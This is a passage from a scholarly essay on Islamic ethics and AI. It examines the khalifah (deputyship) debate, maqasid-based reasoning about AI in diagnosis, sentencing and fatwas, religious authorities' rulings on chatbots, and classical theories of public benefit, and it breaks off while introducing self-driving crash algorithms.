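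Steppat found that by the nineteenth century, the idea of all humanity as God's deputy was generally accepted. Its modern supporters include the Egyptian reformer Muhammad 'Abduh, the poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal, and the influential twentieth-century Islamist thinkers Abu al-A'la al-Mawdudi and Sayyid Qutb. Qutb wrote that the divine will had "handed over the reins of the earth to man". The idea suited a period when many Muslims lived under European rule and reformers were urging them to rebuild their societies by their own efforts. According to Saleem's *The Baseless Doctrine of Vicegerency of Man*, some scholars also applied the idea to politics, coining the term "popular vicegerency" as an alternative to the popular sovereignty of a democracy. Under this doctrine, each person has some power, but only as God's delegate.

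Environmental writers drew a more cautious lesson from the same idea. In *Who is Man?*, Nasr warned that modern man was close to destroying the earth just when his conquest of it seemed complete. Muslims who shared this alarm could reply that a deputy looks after property that belongs to someone else. Tlili describes a similar response among defenders of several religions. When critics accuse a religion of putting humans above animals, its defenders reinterpret that superiority as stewardship, in which people care for other creatures and avoid harming them.

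AbuTaleb and colleagues' argument about data centres belongs to this environmental line of thought. But Qutb's language of reins and free play could just as easily support building more of them. To choose between these readings, a Muslim would need to know what God, as owner, instructed, which the word khalifah does not specify.

### The case against deputyship

Ja'far Sheikh Idris (1931–2025), a Sudanese philosopher, challenged the modern view in *Is Man the Vicegerent of God?* According to islam.wiki's *Editorial Introduction*, he asked whether the Qur'an supports the sweeping claims about human authority that people have based on the word khalifah. The site's *معنى الخليفة في القرآن الكريم* ("The Meaning of Khalifah in the Noble Qur'an") presents the case further by comparing 2:30 with the verses that use the plural of khalifah. In 7:69, God reminds a people that he made them successors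 after the people of Noah. In 10:73, the survivors of the flood succeed those who drowned. In 10:14, God puts a new people in the place of an earlier one to see how they will act. If the plural so often describes people who follow others, a reader needs a good reason to give the singular a different meaning in 2:30.

The site also argues that the angels would hardly have expected corruption and bloodshed if God had announced a representative with a divine mandate. This argument is less persuasive, because kings do appoint violent governors, and the angels may have been shocked that God was giving such a creature so high a post.

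God answers the angels by appealing to his own knowledge, and in the following verses he teaches Adam the names of things. According to islam.wiki, the story sets human beings apart by their capacity to know, not by an appointment to rule. On this reading, 2:30 distinguishes humans from machines much less firmly than it would if God had appointed humans to rule, because a program can also name and classify things, and may do it better than a person.

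Other critics object on theological grounds. Ibn Taymiyya, a jurist who died in 1328, rejected the title "deputy of God" because a khalifah stands in for someone who is absent, and God is never absent. A modern fatwa, IslamQA's *No one is described as the khaleefah of Allaah*, makes the same argument and holds that God makes people khalifahs of one another, as one individual or nation replaces another that has perished. Critics can also point to a story about Abu Bakr, the first caliph, recounted in Mahajjah's *Accusation of Him not Being the Khalifah of Rasulullah*. When a man called him "khalifah of Allah", he replied that he was the khalifah of God's Messenger, not of God, and was content with that. Abu Bakr was talking about his own title, so his answer does not settle what 2:30 means. But if the report is sound, it suggests that he thought the grander title improper even though he had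 good reason to value it.

Tlili is mainly concerned with how deputyship affects the rest of creation. She argues that it makes humans resemble God as no other creature does, which is hard to reconcile with the Qur'anic teaching that God is one and unlike anything else. As an example, she cites Rashad Khalifa's translation of 2:30, which renders khalifah as "a temporary God". She thinks many Muslims would dislike the wording but accept the role it describes.

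Tlili reads the Qur'an as centred on God rather than humanity. Any being that worships and obeys God can have his favour, so neither being human nor being intelligent confers a higher status. On this reading, an AI system would gain no standing with God just by reasoning well. She argues that the verses on succession do not praise human beings either. In them, God tells the successors to be grateful and obedient, says that he is testing them, and warns that he can replace them in turn.

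She also sees a correlation between the modern exaggeration of human status and Muslims' worsening attitudes towards nature over the last century or so. This is the weakest part of her case, much weaker than her argument from the succession verses, because industry and population grew enormously over the same period and would have damaged the environment whatever Muslims believed about Adam.

### David and the replies

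The best evidence for deputyship is Qur'an 38:26, where God tells David that he has made him a khalifah on earth, "so judge between the people in truth". The "so" means that the command to judge follows from David's being a khalifah. This makes more sense if khalifah implies authority than if it means only that David came after someone.

According to Tlili, Rudi Paret, a German translator of the Qur'an, answered that David was replacing an earlier king, probably Saul. David naturally exercised authority, but the title did not refer to it. The historians Patricia Crone and Martin Hinds rejected this view, citing commentators who disagreed with it. Tlili replies that those commentators mostly wrote under the influence of the caliphate, so one would expect them to disagree with Paret even if he were right. She adds that God tells David to judge between human beings, not to rule the earth and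 all its creatures.

Saleem asks why God would single out David as his khalifah in 38:26 if every human being already was one. He raises the same problem about 24:55, where God promises to make believers khalifahs in the land, since they would not need that promise if they had been khalifahs from birth. A defender could say that God was giving David a special task within an office that everyone holds, as a state might choose one citizen to be a judge. That is possible, but the defender would be conceding that 38:26 does not establish that all human beings are God's deputies. The verse does give good evidence that a khalifah can have authority.

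Saleem prefers a third reading, which he takes from the Pakistani scholar Javed Ahmad Ghamidi. He argues that khalifah in 2:30 means someone vested with power and authority, without implying that this person represents God or replaces a predecessor. Saleem thinks the word developed like *warith*, which originally meant "heir" but in 15:23 describes God as the owner of everything, although God inherits from nobody. He also argues that if khalifah meant "successor" in 2:30, Arabic would require a definite article or a noun identifying whose successor is meant. This seems too strict, because a speaker can announce "a successor" and leave the listener to work out whose. The comparison with *warith* is more convincing, and the reading fits David's case well.

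Some verses also use the root for a stand-in. *The Multiplicity of Caliphs and the Unity of the Ummah*, an Arabic work on the caliphate, cites 7:142, where Moses uses a verb from this root to ask his brother Aaron to take his place among the people. Aaron is plainly a deputy, so the root already had this sense in the Qur'an, before the caliphs. However, Moses was about to leave, and Ibn Taymiyya thought that God could never be absent. A defender of the deputy reading has to say that appointing a deputy does not always imply absence. A king sitting in his palace can appoint a judge in the same city, perhaps as an honour or a test for the judge.

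The successor reading is not entirely secure either. Ghaffar (2026), in *History and political Theology*, compares the Qur'an's use of khalifah with Syriac ideas of vicarious kingship, in which a king rules on behalf of another. He concludes that the Qur'an rejects the idea that new groups replace believing ones in history. This need not conflict with Tlili's evidence, since in Qur'an 5:54, which she cites, God threatens to replace people who abandon their religion. But it does count against reading every use of the word simply as one community displacing another.

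The evidence as a whole suggests that "successor" was the more common early understanding of 2:30, and that "deputy of God" became prominent later and was applied to all humanity later still. Muslims can still legitimately adopt the deputy reading if they think later scholars saw something true in the verse. But a writer on AI who presents human deputyship as the plain meaning of the Qur'an claims too much.

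### What remains of the argument about AI

The successor reading supports almost the same demand for restraint. A farmer who takes over land after the landlord has evicted the previous tenant for ruining the soil is not the landlord's agent, but he has good reason to look after the soil. In the same way, people whom God has put in the place of others "to see how you would act" (10:14, islam.wiki translation) must expect him to judge how they use their power. AbuTaleb and colleagues could therefore keep their claims about engineers and data centres without claiming that anyone is God's deputy. Saleem's reading would support those claims equally well, provided that those whom God gives power must answer to him for it.

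Refusing to hand work over to machines is harder to justify if humans are successors, because a successor holds no delegated authority that he must keep to himself. A farmer may plough the field himself or hire a machine to do it, as long as he answers for the result. The Qur'an gives little support to the further argument that, if humans replaced the jinn, machines could one day replace humans. God does the replacing in the succession verses, and in 5:54 the replacements are people who love him. A company that builds its own successor has no such appointment from God. Still, the word "successor" does not itself rule out replacement by machines, whereas a deputy could say that he had no right to resign in favour of one.

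Even if humans are God's deputies, Aryan and Mostashreq (2025) ask whether deputyship is only a moral mission in a person's own life or also a mandate to organise society. On the narrower view, a judge would have to govern his own conduct, but Qur'an 2:30 would have no bearing on whether his court should use an algorithm.

Grounding human accountability in amanah avoids most of this dispute. The word khalifah does not appear in 33:72, the verse on the trust, and no step in the argument from the trust to accountability requires humans to be God's deputies. Some writers do join the two ideas. *The Multiplicity of Caliphs and the Unity of the Ummah*, for example, connects the khalifah with the trust and distinguishes verses about political leadership from verses about everyone's duties. Amanah can also support care for the environment, as it does in Belabes's reading of 2:29.

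Verses 4:58 and 38:26 are more useful to a court than any theory of humanity's rank. In 4:58 God commands people to judge fairly, and in 38:26 he commands David to judge truthfully and not to follow his desires. A judge can apply both commands to himself whether he considers David God's deputy or Saul's successor. Neither command settles whether courts may use algorithms. A supporter of COMPAS could say that a program has no desires to follow, and an opponent could answer that its scores may reproduce the prejudices of the people whose decisions went into its data.

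As shown earlier, amanah alone does not forbid a judge to delegate sentencing. The argument from deputyship adds that a deputy may not pass on his authority, but that is not true of all deputies. A governor who lets a clerk issue fishing permits has not abandoned his province, and kings often allow their deputies to appoint deputies of their own. So even if khalifah means God's deputy, the argument's defenders must still show that God's terms forbid this particular delegation. If they can, the prohibition will bind a trustee as firmly as a deputy, so they will not need to win the dispute over khalifah.

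## How maqasid reasoning restricts algorithmic decisions

Many writers use the purposes of Islamic law (maqasid) to argue that God forbids delegating a particular decision to an algorithm. They can make this argument without settling whether humans are God's deputies, because it concerns how the system affects religion, life, intellect, lineage and property.

A jurist using maqasid reasoning first checks whether the Qur'an or the hadith already settles the matter. If neither does, he works out which of the five purposes the system would serve and which it would damage. He then sorts each benefit and harm into one of the three tiers (essentials, needs and enhancements) and considers how likely it is and how many people it would affect. A threat to an essential normally outweighs a gain in convenience. Suppose an Islamic bank wants a program to decide applications for home finance within seconds.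 The shorter wait is an enhancement, but a family the program wrongly refuses may lose its home. The jurist would probably tell the bank to keep its loan officers, unless they wrongly refuse just as many families. The verdict often depends on this comparison with human error, which is easy to forget.

### Diagnosis and sentencing

Raquib, Channa and colleagues (2022) apply maqasid reasoning to medicine and criminal justice in *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence*. Their medical example is a program that diagnoses disease. Since doctors can already do this, Raquib and colleagues see the program's contribution as speed, which they class as an enhancement. But a wrong diagnosis can kill, and life is an essential. They conclude that a hospital should avoid AI diagnosis adopted simply for efficiency if it puts lives at greater risk than a human doctor would.

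The objection therefore applies only if the program offers nothing but speed and is more dangerous than a doctor. Both are questions of fact, and the answers can change as programs improve.

A Swedish trial provides evidence on both for one kind of diagnosis. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. False alarms did not increase, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

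The reasoning of Raquib and colleagues now favours using AI to detect cancer. Finding more cancers directly helps preserve life, so the benefit is no longer just an enhancement, and a hospital that refuses the tool has to justify the cancers it misses as a result. A jurist could have opposed AI diagnosis in 2022 and supported it in 2026 on the same principles.

The trial's figures cover cancer detection, not deaths. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Radiologists still read the images, so the trial is evidence for using AI to assist them, not to replace them.

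Raquib and colleagues treat sentencing differently. They apply *sadd al-dhara'i'*, the rule against otherwise permitted acts that are likely to lead to harm, to a court that uses a risk score, such as one from COMPAS, as one input when it sentences a defendant. They argue that the rule prohibits the system because a wrong sentence could ruin a person's life.

This test is much stricter than the medical one. The judge in the example still makes the decision, so the ban covers decision support as well as delegation. Raquib and colleagues do not compare sentencing with the score to sentencing without it, although judges have always sentenced some people wrongly. If the possibility of a wrong sentence were enough to justify a ban, judges could not sentence anyone, even without the score. Applying the medical test would instead mean checking whether judges pass more unjust sentences with the score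 than without it.

The paper has better evidence elsewhere, in an analysis of COMPAS that it cites. The analysis found that the program labelled many black defendants high-risk when white defendants with similar or worse profiles did not get that label. The rule requires harm to be likely, not merely possible, and this finding meets that requirement. But it supports banning only COMPAS and programs with the same flaw, not every risk score.

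One defence of the tougher test is that the state punishes people deliberately, whereas a misdiagnosis is an accident, so the state owes people greater certainty. That is a good reason to be stricter with courts than with hospitals. But it applies equally to an unreliable witness or a tired judge, and it doesn't settle whether the score makes sentences more or less reliable.

Two of the paper's authors had helped convene a conference on Islamic ethics and AI in Lahore in December 2021. Participants endorsed the maxim that puts preventing harm first, but also agreed that certain or highly probable harms and benefits take priority over hypothetical ones. By that standard, a ban on risk scores needs evidence about actual criminal sentences.

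Driverless cars are the paper's least convincing example. Supporters say that the cars will reduce accidents. Raquib and colleagues reply that nobody knows this for certain, and that driving should also teach people responsibility and empathy. They argue that a person who never learns self-control might not kill anyone on the road but could still kill someone in a rage. This argument is hard to reconcile with their own ranking. If the cars did save lives, they would protect an essential, and lessons in self-control could outweigh that only if they also saved lives, which the paper gives no evidence for.

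### From general purposes to design rules

Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, judge AI in general by the five purposes. They approve of systems that improve healthcare, education or access to finance, and object to those that invade privacy or perpetuate bias. They also argue that automated decisions in medicine, finance and the courts weaken accountability before God, because fewer morally important choices come from a person's deliberate intention.

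These criteria work well for systems that are clearly good or clearly bad, but many systems do some good and some harm. A hospital might improve its diagnoses by pooling every patient's records without asking permission. This could help preserve life but would compromise patients' privacy, so the hospital still needs a way to decide what to build.

AbuTaleb and colleagues try to derive design rules from the maqasid in stages. They begin with the general purposes, such as protecting the intellect, which they consider too broad to regulate an algorithm directly. They therefore propose that scholars and technologists derive objectives specific to the digital world. For example, they suggest that generative AI should transparently support human moral reasoning, not deceptively replace it. That objective explains specific design rules, such as requiring a system to disclose its limitations or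 to send personal religious questions to a qualified scholar.

The restriction on machines comes from the middle stage, the digital objective. Protecting the intellect does not by itself rule out a program that makes moral judgments, since a program that caught a judge's faulty reasoning might also protect the intellect. A challenge to the design rules should therefore start with the digital objective, because the five purposes are compatible with several such objectives.

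### The jurisprudence of balancing

For hard cases, AbuTaleb and colleagues use *fiqh al-muwazanat*, the jurisprudence of balancing. One of the three situations it covers is a choice between two benefits, as when a Muslim school can afford an AI tutor or a tool for preserving Arabic, but not both. Jurists then prefer what is obligatory to what is recommended, and what helps many people to what helps a few.

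When every option does harm, the jurist looks for the least harmful. The precedent is the Prophet's decision not to rebuild the Ka'ba on its original foundations. Rebuilding it was preferable on religious grounds but might have shaken the faith of recent converts.

In most AI systems, benefit and harm come from the same source. An algorithm that recommends videos can introduce a Muslim to scholars on another continent but also keep him watching until three in the morning.

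AbuTaleb and colleagues set five conditions for balancing. Each has classical roots, although they acknowledge that the list of five is modern:

1. **Purposes and maxims.** The jurist must know what the law protects and the maxims that guide its application, such as the priority of preventing harm.
2. **The effective cause** (*tahqiq al-manat*). He must check that a new case really has the feature on which an existing ruling depends. Before applying the rules for tools to an AI system, for example, he should ask whether its unpredictability makes a difference.
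3. **Present reality** (*fiqh al-waqi'*). He must understand how the technology works and what it does to people.
4. **Consequences** (*i'tibar al-ma'alat*). He must look beyond the immediate effects. An AI tutor might raise marks this year but weaken the relationship through which teachers pass on wisdom and character.
5. **Priorities** (*fiqh al-awlawiyyat*). He must rank the issues by how many people they affect, how severe and certain the effects are, and whether there are alternatives.

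The third condition is especially hard to meet for AI, because a jurist who studied the models of 2024 may be wrong about those of 2026. AbuTaleb and colleagues also warn non-specialists not to draw conclusions from the framework on their own.

### The case of AI fatwas

AbuTaleb and colleagues work through one case in full, the use of AI to issue fatwas. Jan (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, observes that Muslims increasingly ask chatbots religious questions they once reserved for qualified scholars.

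Using AI for religious guidance has considerable benefits. There are about 1.9 billion Muslims and too few scholars, and AbuTaleb and colleagues accept that for many people in Muslim-minority regions, the practical alternative to AI is no guidance. Someone using an online fatwa bank has to find a question that matches her own, whereas a model can adapt its answer to her school of law, her country and how much she already knows. AI can also search a huge legal literature and give consistent answers on settled points.

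Some of the harms have changed as models have improved. Tests of legal research tools in 2024 found hallucination rates of 17% to 34%. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that newer systems rarely invent citations but still misread the context of a case or apply a precedent where it does not belong. A questioner may find such a mistake harder to detect than an invented book, because the source is real.

In a 2021 study, GPT-3 produced violent associations in two-thirds of its responses to prompts about Muslims. AbuTaleb and colleagues now worry more about a subtler bias, in which models trained mainly on English and Western texts gradually recast Islamic law in secular terms. They add that a model lacks a mufti's spiritual insight, as well as the years of study and the teacher's licence (*ijaza*) that qualify a scholar.

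They class wider access to religious information as an enhancement, because waiting for a fatwa is usually no more than inconvenient. Accurate guidance protects religion itself, which is an essential, so they conclude that the harm of inaccurate guidance far outweighs the benefit of wider access.

The second condition lets AbuTaleb and colleagues avoid a total ban. Jurists distinguish issuing a ruling from transmitting an established one, which even a child can do by reading aloud from a book. They would let AI retrieve settled rulings, teach basic principles and help scholars with research, but not issue fatwas independently, derive new rulings or apply general rules to a person's circumstances. Teaching systems would need prominent disclaimers, regular review by scholars and a clear instruction to take personal questions to a qualified person. Muslim organisations that use AI for religious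 purposes would set up committees of scholars and technical experts to approve the tools and later changes.

If a woman with diabetes asks a chatbot whether she has to fast in Ramadan, these guidelines would let it tell her that the Qur'an allows the sick to postpone the fast, but not whether her diabetes is serious enough. It should send her to a scholar for that judgment, and the scholar would probably want to hear from her doctor. The distinction is sensible, but she may apply the general rule to herself. And if the chatbot first asked about her insulin and then chose which rule to show her, it would come close to deciding her case while appearing only to pass on a rule.

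The ranking is more doubtful. AbuTaleb and colleagues compare one person's inconvenience with a danger to the whole religion. But one wrong answer about shortening prayers on a journey does not undermine Islam, and a whole community without guidance suffers more than inconvenience. AbuTaleb and colleagues themselves say that some people have no scholar to ask, and for those people access looks more like a need. Egypt's official fatwa institution, Dar al-Ifta, similarly writes in *E-Fatwa in the AI Age* that connecting classical scholarship with modern technology is "no longer a luxury" but an essential service for Muslim minorities. It clearly ranks access higher than AbuTaleb and colleagues do, though it was not defending fatwas without muftis.

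The ban would stand even if access were classed as a need, because an essential takes priority over a need, but the alternatives would matter more. AbuTaleb and colleagues prefer AI that assists scholars to AI that replaces them. If a mufti with a good search tool can answer five times as many questions, the ban does questioners very little harm, but it harms them a great deal if they still wait for months.

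They permit retrieval and teaching, but these uses could also encourage the habit of consulting machines that they invoke *sadd al-dhara'i'* to prevent. They seem to assume that disclaimers and referrals will keep the habit from forming. Researchers could test this by counting how many users contact a scholar after a chatbot tells them to.

The ban depends only partly on today's error rates. AbuTaleb and colleagues accept that a purpose-built system with carefully chosen sources would reduce the bias and the drift, and better models may make fewer legal mistakes. If those harms became small, the ban would rest mainly on accountable authorship and the scholar's spiritual insight, neither of which comes from weighing a system's effects.

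### What religious authorities have said

Dar al-Ifta reached a similar verdict before AbuTaleb and colleagues published theirs. In September 2025 someone who often consulted AI applications about religious rulings asked whether this was allowed. Dar al-Ifta's *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء* ("The Ruling on Using AI Applications to Seek Fatwas") gives the answer of Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad. He ruled that AI is permissible in principle, because God has placed what is in the heavens and on earth at humanity's service, and a tool has the same ruling as the purpose it serves. But he ruled that Muslims may not rely on it for fatwas, because no program has "until now" matched the flexibility of a human mufti, who adjusts an answer to the time, the place and the questioner's circumstances.

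The words "until now" limit this ruling to current technology. ‘Ayyad also cites the principle that a ruling applies when its cause is present and lapses when the cause is absent. If a program could handle circumstances as well as a mufti, his stated reason would no longer hold, and he would need another one to keep the prohibition.

In *Yapay Zekâ ve İnanç* ("Artificial Intelligence and Faith"), Mohammed Gamal Abdelnour (2026) argues that even a system that knew more than any living scholar would lack moral authority, because a questioner also wants to know who will answer for any harm the advice does. His argument is close to the idea of accountable authorship, and it leaves scholars free to use AI to search thousands of classical texts.

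Officials repeated the restriction in the second half of 2026. In July, Mustafa Abdel Karim, a member of the Grand Mufti's senior advisory committee, said on television that programs such as ChatGPT were useful for research but could not replace scholars. According to the Egyptian news site Veto, he objected that specialists had not necessarily reviewed all the data behind them. On December 1, the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reported that the secretary-general of the Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs had said that AI tools were neither an approved religious reference nor a standard for judging what Islamic law requires. Indonesia's Ministry of Religious Affairs takes a similar view. One of its directors said that people who need a ruling or a fatwa must still turn to scholars and religious institutions, according to *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* ("An AI Religious Teacher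 Cannot Be a Religious Reference") (Layli, 2026).

These authorities are not hostile to the technology. In early November Egypt's Ministry of Religious Endowments opened a media centre that is meant to use AI in religious communication, and Veto reported that the secretary-general of al-Azhar's Islamic Research Academy had congratulated the minister on it. ‘Ayyad considers whether the Prophet would use AI if he were alive today, and answers in *Resolving Family Issues* that the Prophet taught Muslims to use available tools in ways that serve human well-being.

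Abdel Karim also compared religion with medicine, saying that people trust their bodies only to doctors and should not trust their religion to non-specialists. The comparison is an argument against patients relying on a chatbot alone, but it supports specialists using AI well, as the Swedish radiologists did when they found more cancers with its help.

The agreement among these officials is good evidence of current religious policy, particularly in Egypt. It is weaker evidence that the restriction is right, because most of them belong to the same state religious establishment, and all of them represent institutions that would lose authority if people took their questions to machines. Some of their objections will also last longer than others, since specialists could review a model's data, which would answer Abdel Karim's objection but not Abdelnour's.

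### Who decides what belongs in which tier

A critic can object that these writers reach the verdicts they want by choosing how to classify each benefit and harm. Raquib and colleagues classify faster diagnosis as an enhancement, but it would have sounded like an essential if they had called it earlier treatment. They acknowledge part of the problem. Their paper places a list of social goods drawn up by Raquib under the five purposes, and they say that it is "not an agreed upon list".

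The objection is awkward for them because they make a similar one against utilitarians, arguing that any calculation of utility reflects the calculator's bias. They answer that Islamic law measures consequences against fixed purposes, not an individual's idea of benefit. The five purposes are fairly stable, but someone still has to decide what falls under them, and that person can be biased too.

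Classifying a harm under one purpose rather than another often makes little difference to the ruling. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Maqāṣid Al-Sharīa's Perspective* places the fight against misinformation under the protection of the intellect, while AbuTaleb and colleagues treat false religious guidance mainly as a threat to religion. An invented fatwa against vaccination could fall under the protection of intellect, religion or life. All three are essentials, so a jurist would condemn it under any of them.

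Adding a new purpose to the maqasid can greatly change how far they restrict algorithmic decisions. Kannike and Fahm list the usual five purposes, but when they discuss privacy they also count dignity and personal autonomy among the things that the purposes protect. Other scholars have extended the list too. If autonomy is a purpose of the law, there is a presumption against every automated decision about a person. Writers who add it have therefore assumed much of what the argument about human authority was supposed to prove.

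The choice of tier can decide a case, as it nearly does with access to fatwas. The best defence of the method is that it makes such choices visible. A reader who thinks AbuTaleb and colleagues undervalue access can find the step where they do so and argue for changing it. That would be harder if they had only declared that machines must not give fatwas.

Evidence can also constrain how an author classifies a system. Raquib and colleagues based their verdict on diagnosis on a comparison with human doctors, so a trial could count against it. Their verdict on sentencing rests on no such comparison, and it is hard to say what finding would change it. Writers could make their classifications more credible by stating in advance what evidence would move a system from one tier to another.

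AbuTaleb and colleagues suggest that seminaries and research institutions keep a regularly updated public list of AI issues, ranked by purpose and priority. Institutions would still rank some issues differently, and sometimes they should. A council in Cairo, where a questioner can telephone Dar al-Ifta, might reasonably class chatbot access to religious rulings as an enhancement, while a council in a country with three qualified scholars might reasonably class it as a need.

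## How public benefit is used to permit algorithmic decisions

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes it permissible by default to develop and use AI. The Academy is the fiqh council of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which has 57 member states, and it adopted the resolution in Doha in May 2025. It attached six conditions:

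1. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes of the AI must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

The English text does not require a human to make decisions, or even to review them. A city could let a program award every market stall licence and still meet all six conditions, as long as the program did some good, the criteria were public and the applicants' data stayed safe.

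The omission is noticeable because, at the same session, the Academy reserved other decisions for particular people. One resolution in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2025) leaves courts to determine whether someone has lost legal capacity through mental illness. Another allows only scholars qualified for ijtihad to apply *istishab*, the presumption that an earlier ruling continues until there is evidence for a change. These rules divide decisions among people, not between people and machines, but the Academy could have named a decision-maker for AI in the same way.

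According to IslamOnline, an Arabic-language site that summarised the session's papers, the scholars who wrote them had agreed that AI is permissible by default but may not serve as a judge. They reasoned that a machine does not meet the classical conditions for the office, and that a judge may have to observe the parties in person to notice a doubt that rules out one of the law's fixed punishments. They would let AI organise case files and check witnesses' documents, and some would accept its output as circumstantial evidence. They allowed AI to help with fatwas only under supervision, although one thought a "robot mufti" might someday become an active member of a fiqh academy.

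Scholars disagreed about whether a software agent may offer, buy and sell goods on a person's behalf. Some prohibited such contracts because the agent has no legal capacity. Others permitted them, either by giving the agent a special legal status or by treating its capacity as an extension of its user's. Those who permitted them accepted that decisions could be delegated to software, since no person judges each sale.

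The resolution contains the general permission but not the ban on AI judges. This omission does not mean that the Academy would accept an AI judge. The first condition requires the use to be lawful, so a jurist who believes that Islamic law forbids a machine to judge can apply the ban through that condition. A general permission is also compatible with the declaration of an international meeting of fatwa boards, which Turkey's state religious directorate organised in Istanbul in November 2026. Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026) reports the meeting's conclusion that nobody should regard AI applications as a fatwa authority.

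Under the default, a critic of the market-stall program has to show that it breaks a condition, while the city does not have to show that machines may issue licences. The second condition could reverse this if it meant that every system must be proven useful. An app that turns photographs into cartoons might then be unlawful merely for being pointless. That reading would leave very little of the default and make the Academy stricter about cartoon apps than about video games, which it permitted at the same session as long as they cause no harm and distract nobody from their obligations. The condition more plausibly withdraws permission from systems that do more harm than good, so applying it again requires balancing benefits and harms.

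### When a benefit has to justify something

A default permission differs from an argument from maslaha (public benefit). If no text or established rule forbids an act, a person may do it without showing that it benefits anyone. A jurist needs to argue from maslaha when an act does some harm or seems to conflict with a rule, and the benefit is supposed to outweigh the problem. Classical jurists disagreed about how much a benefit could justify.

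Jurists sorted benefits by what the law's sources say about them. Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Finance* that the law recognises some benefits, rejects others and leaves the rest undetermined. Jurists call the undetermined kind *maslaha mursala*. Al-Ghazali's example of a rejected benefit concerns a king who had broken the Ramadan fast by having sex. The hadith on this offence lists freeing a slave as the first penance, but a scholar told the king to fast for two months instead, reasoning that a rich man would barely notice the price of a slave. Fasting was probably the better deterrent, but al-Ghazali rejected the advice because it replaced what the text had laid down. By the same reasoning, a probate program could not override the Qur'an's inheritance shares to give the poorest heirs more.

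Most uses of algorithms belong to the undetermined kind of public benefit, because the texts do not mention them. Al-Ghazali discussed in *al-Mustasfa*, his book on legal theory, when an undetermined benefit could justify killing innocent people. He imagined an enemy army advancing behind Muslim prisoners. If the defenders hold their fire, the enemy will overrun the country and kill everyone, including the prisoners. He allowed the defenders to shoot because the benefit was essential, certain and universal, meaning that it protected the whole community.

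He refused to extend this to passengers in a sinking boat who could save themselves by throwing one person overboard, because the benefit would reach only a limited group, even if all of them would otherwise drown. He added that only a lottery could choose the victim, and that the law gives no basis for holding one.

Al-Ghazali's test matters when the expected benefit is the only reason for allowing something that would otherwise be wrong, such as shooting a prisoner. Hardly any AI system would pass it. A program that speeds up loan applications, for example, is not essential, its benefits are uncertain, and it helps only the bank and its customers. But the program doesn't need to pass, because speeding up an application is not wrong in itself.

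Al-Shatibi (died 1388) accepted more benefits than al-Ghazali did. In *al-I'tisam*, he required an undetermined benefit to fit the law's purposes without contradicting its proofs, to concern matters whose reasons people can understand, and to protect something essential or relieve real hardship. The second requirement excludes most worship, so a mosque could use a program to manage its car park but not to drop a prayer that few people attend. Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues also cite the modern Syrian scholar al-Buti, who asked how necessary a benefit is, how many people it reaches and how certain it is. His questions resemble al-Ghazali's conditions, but they are easier to apply to everyday software because they produce a ranking instead of a pass or fail.

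Al-Tufi, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1316, took the widest view of public benefit. He started from the hadith "no harm and no returning of harm" and argued that, in people's dealings with each other, benefit takes priority even over a text that conflicts with it. In such a conflict, a jurist treats the text as limited in scope. Al-Tufi exempted worship and the quantities that the law fixes. Most jurists have rejected his view, largely because it lets fallible people set aside revelation whenever they think they know better.

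Al-Tufi offers supporters of algorithmic decisions more than anyone else in the tradition does. If a program settled small claims more accurately than the courts, and in a day instead of a year, the usual view would still reject it for not meeting the conditions for being a judge. A follower of al-Tufi could argue that these conditions exist to secure just verdicts and should be set aside in small claims if they now prevent such verdicts. He would still have to show that the program's verdicts were more just, and the hadith about harm would protect the litigants whom the program wronged.

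### Two readings of benefit

Jurists who agree that maslaha can justify an algorithm may still disagree about what maslaha is. Elmahjub (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, defines it as an ethical state of affairs in harmony with God's will and finds two interpretations of it in the Islamic tradition, one based on welfare or utility and the other on duty. A Muslim can use the first to argue for building the technical infrastructure that lets AI do the most good, and the second to reject decisions based only on calculations of utility. Elmahjub thinks Islamic jurisprudence supports both kinds of argument, and he uses this to advocate pluralism in setting ethical standards for AI, a field that Western ideas have dominated.

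A program that allocates kidneys for transplant could rank patients differently under the utility and duty readings. On the utility reading, the hospital might have it rank patients by the years of life each is likely to gain. On the duty reading, the hospital might give more weight to waiting time, because it promised every patient a fair turn. An old man who has waited six years would rank near the bottom on the utility reading and near the top on the duty reading.

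A program could produce either list without a doctor choosing between the patients, so neither reading by itself implies support for algorithms or opposition to them. Someone who believes in a duty of equal treatment might even prefer the program, because a patient's charm could sway a doctor. The duty reading gives a reason to oppose automation only if one of the duties is to have a person consider the case, and that duty needs a separate argument.

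If Islamic law supports both readings of maslaha (public benefit), appealing to it cannot settle a dispute about AI until the speaker explains which reading they mean and why. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single Islamic verdict. Elmahjub can reply that secular ethics has the same division, and that acknowledging the division is more honest than hiding it.

The article prompted Raquib's *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023) in the same journal. Raquib and colleagues' earlier complaint about bias in utilitarian calculations is a partly persuasive objection to the utility reading, since someone has to decide how many years of life a kidney is likely to give each patient and whether years are the right measure. It is less persuasive once a hospital publishes those choices and lets others challenge them. The same objection applies to a duty-based ranking,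 because someone has to decide when each patient's wait begins.

### Crash algorithms

With a self-driving car, people have to choose between the two readings before they see the case. Kasap (2025), in *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles*, points out that predictable algorithms let people determine in advance, for the first time, how a vehicle will respond to an unavoidable accident. A human driver with half a second to react may do almost anything, and few people would call that reaction a policy. The car follows a policy that an engineer may have written two years earlier in another country.

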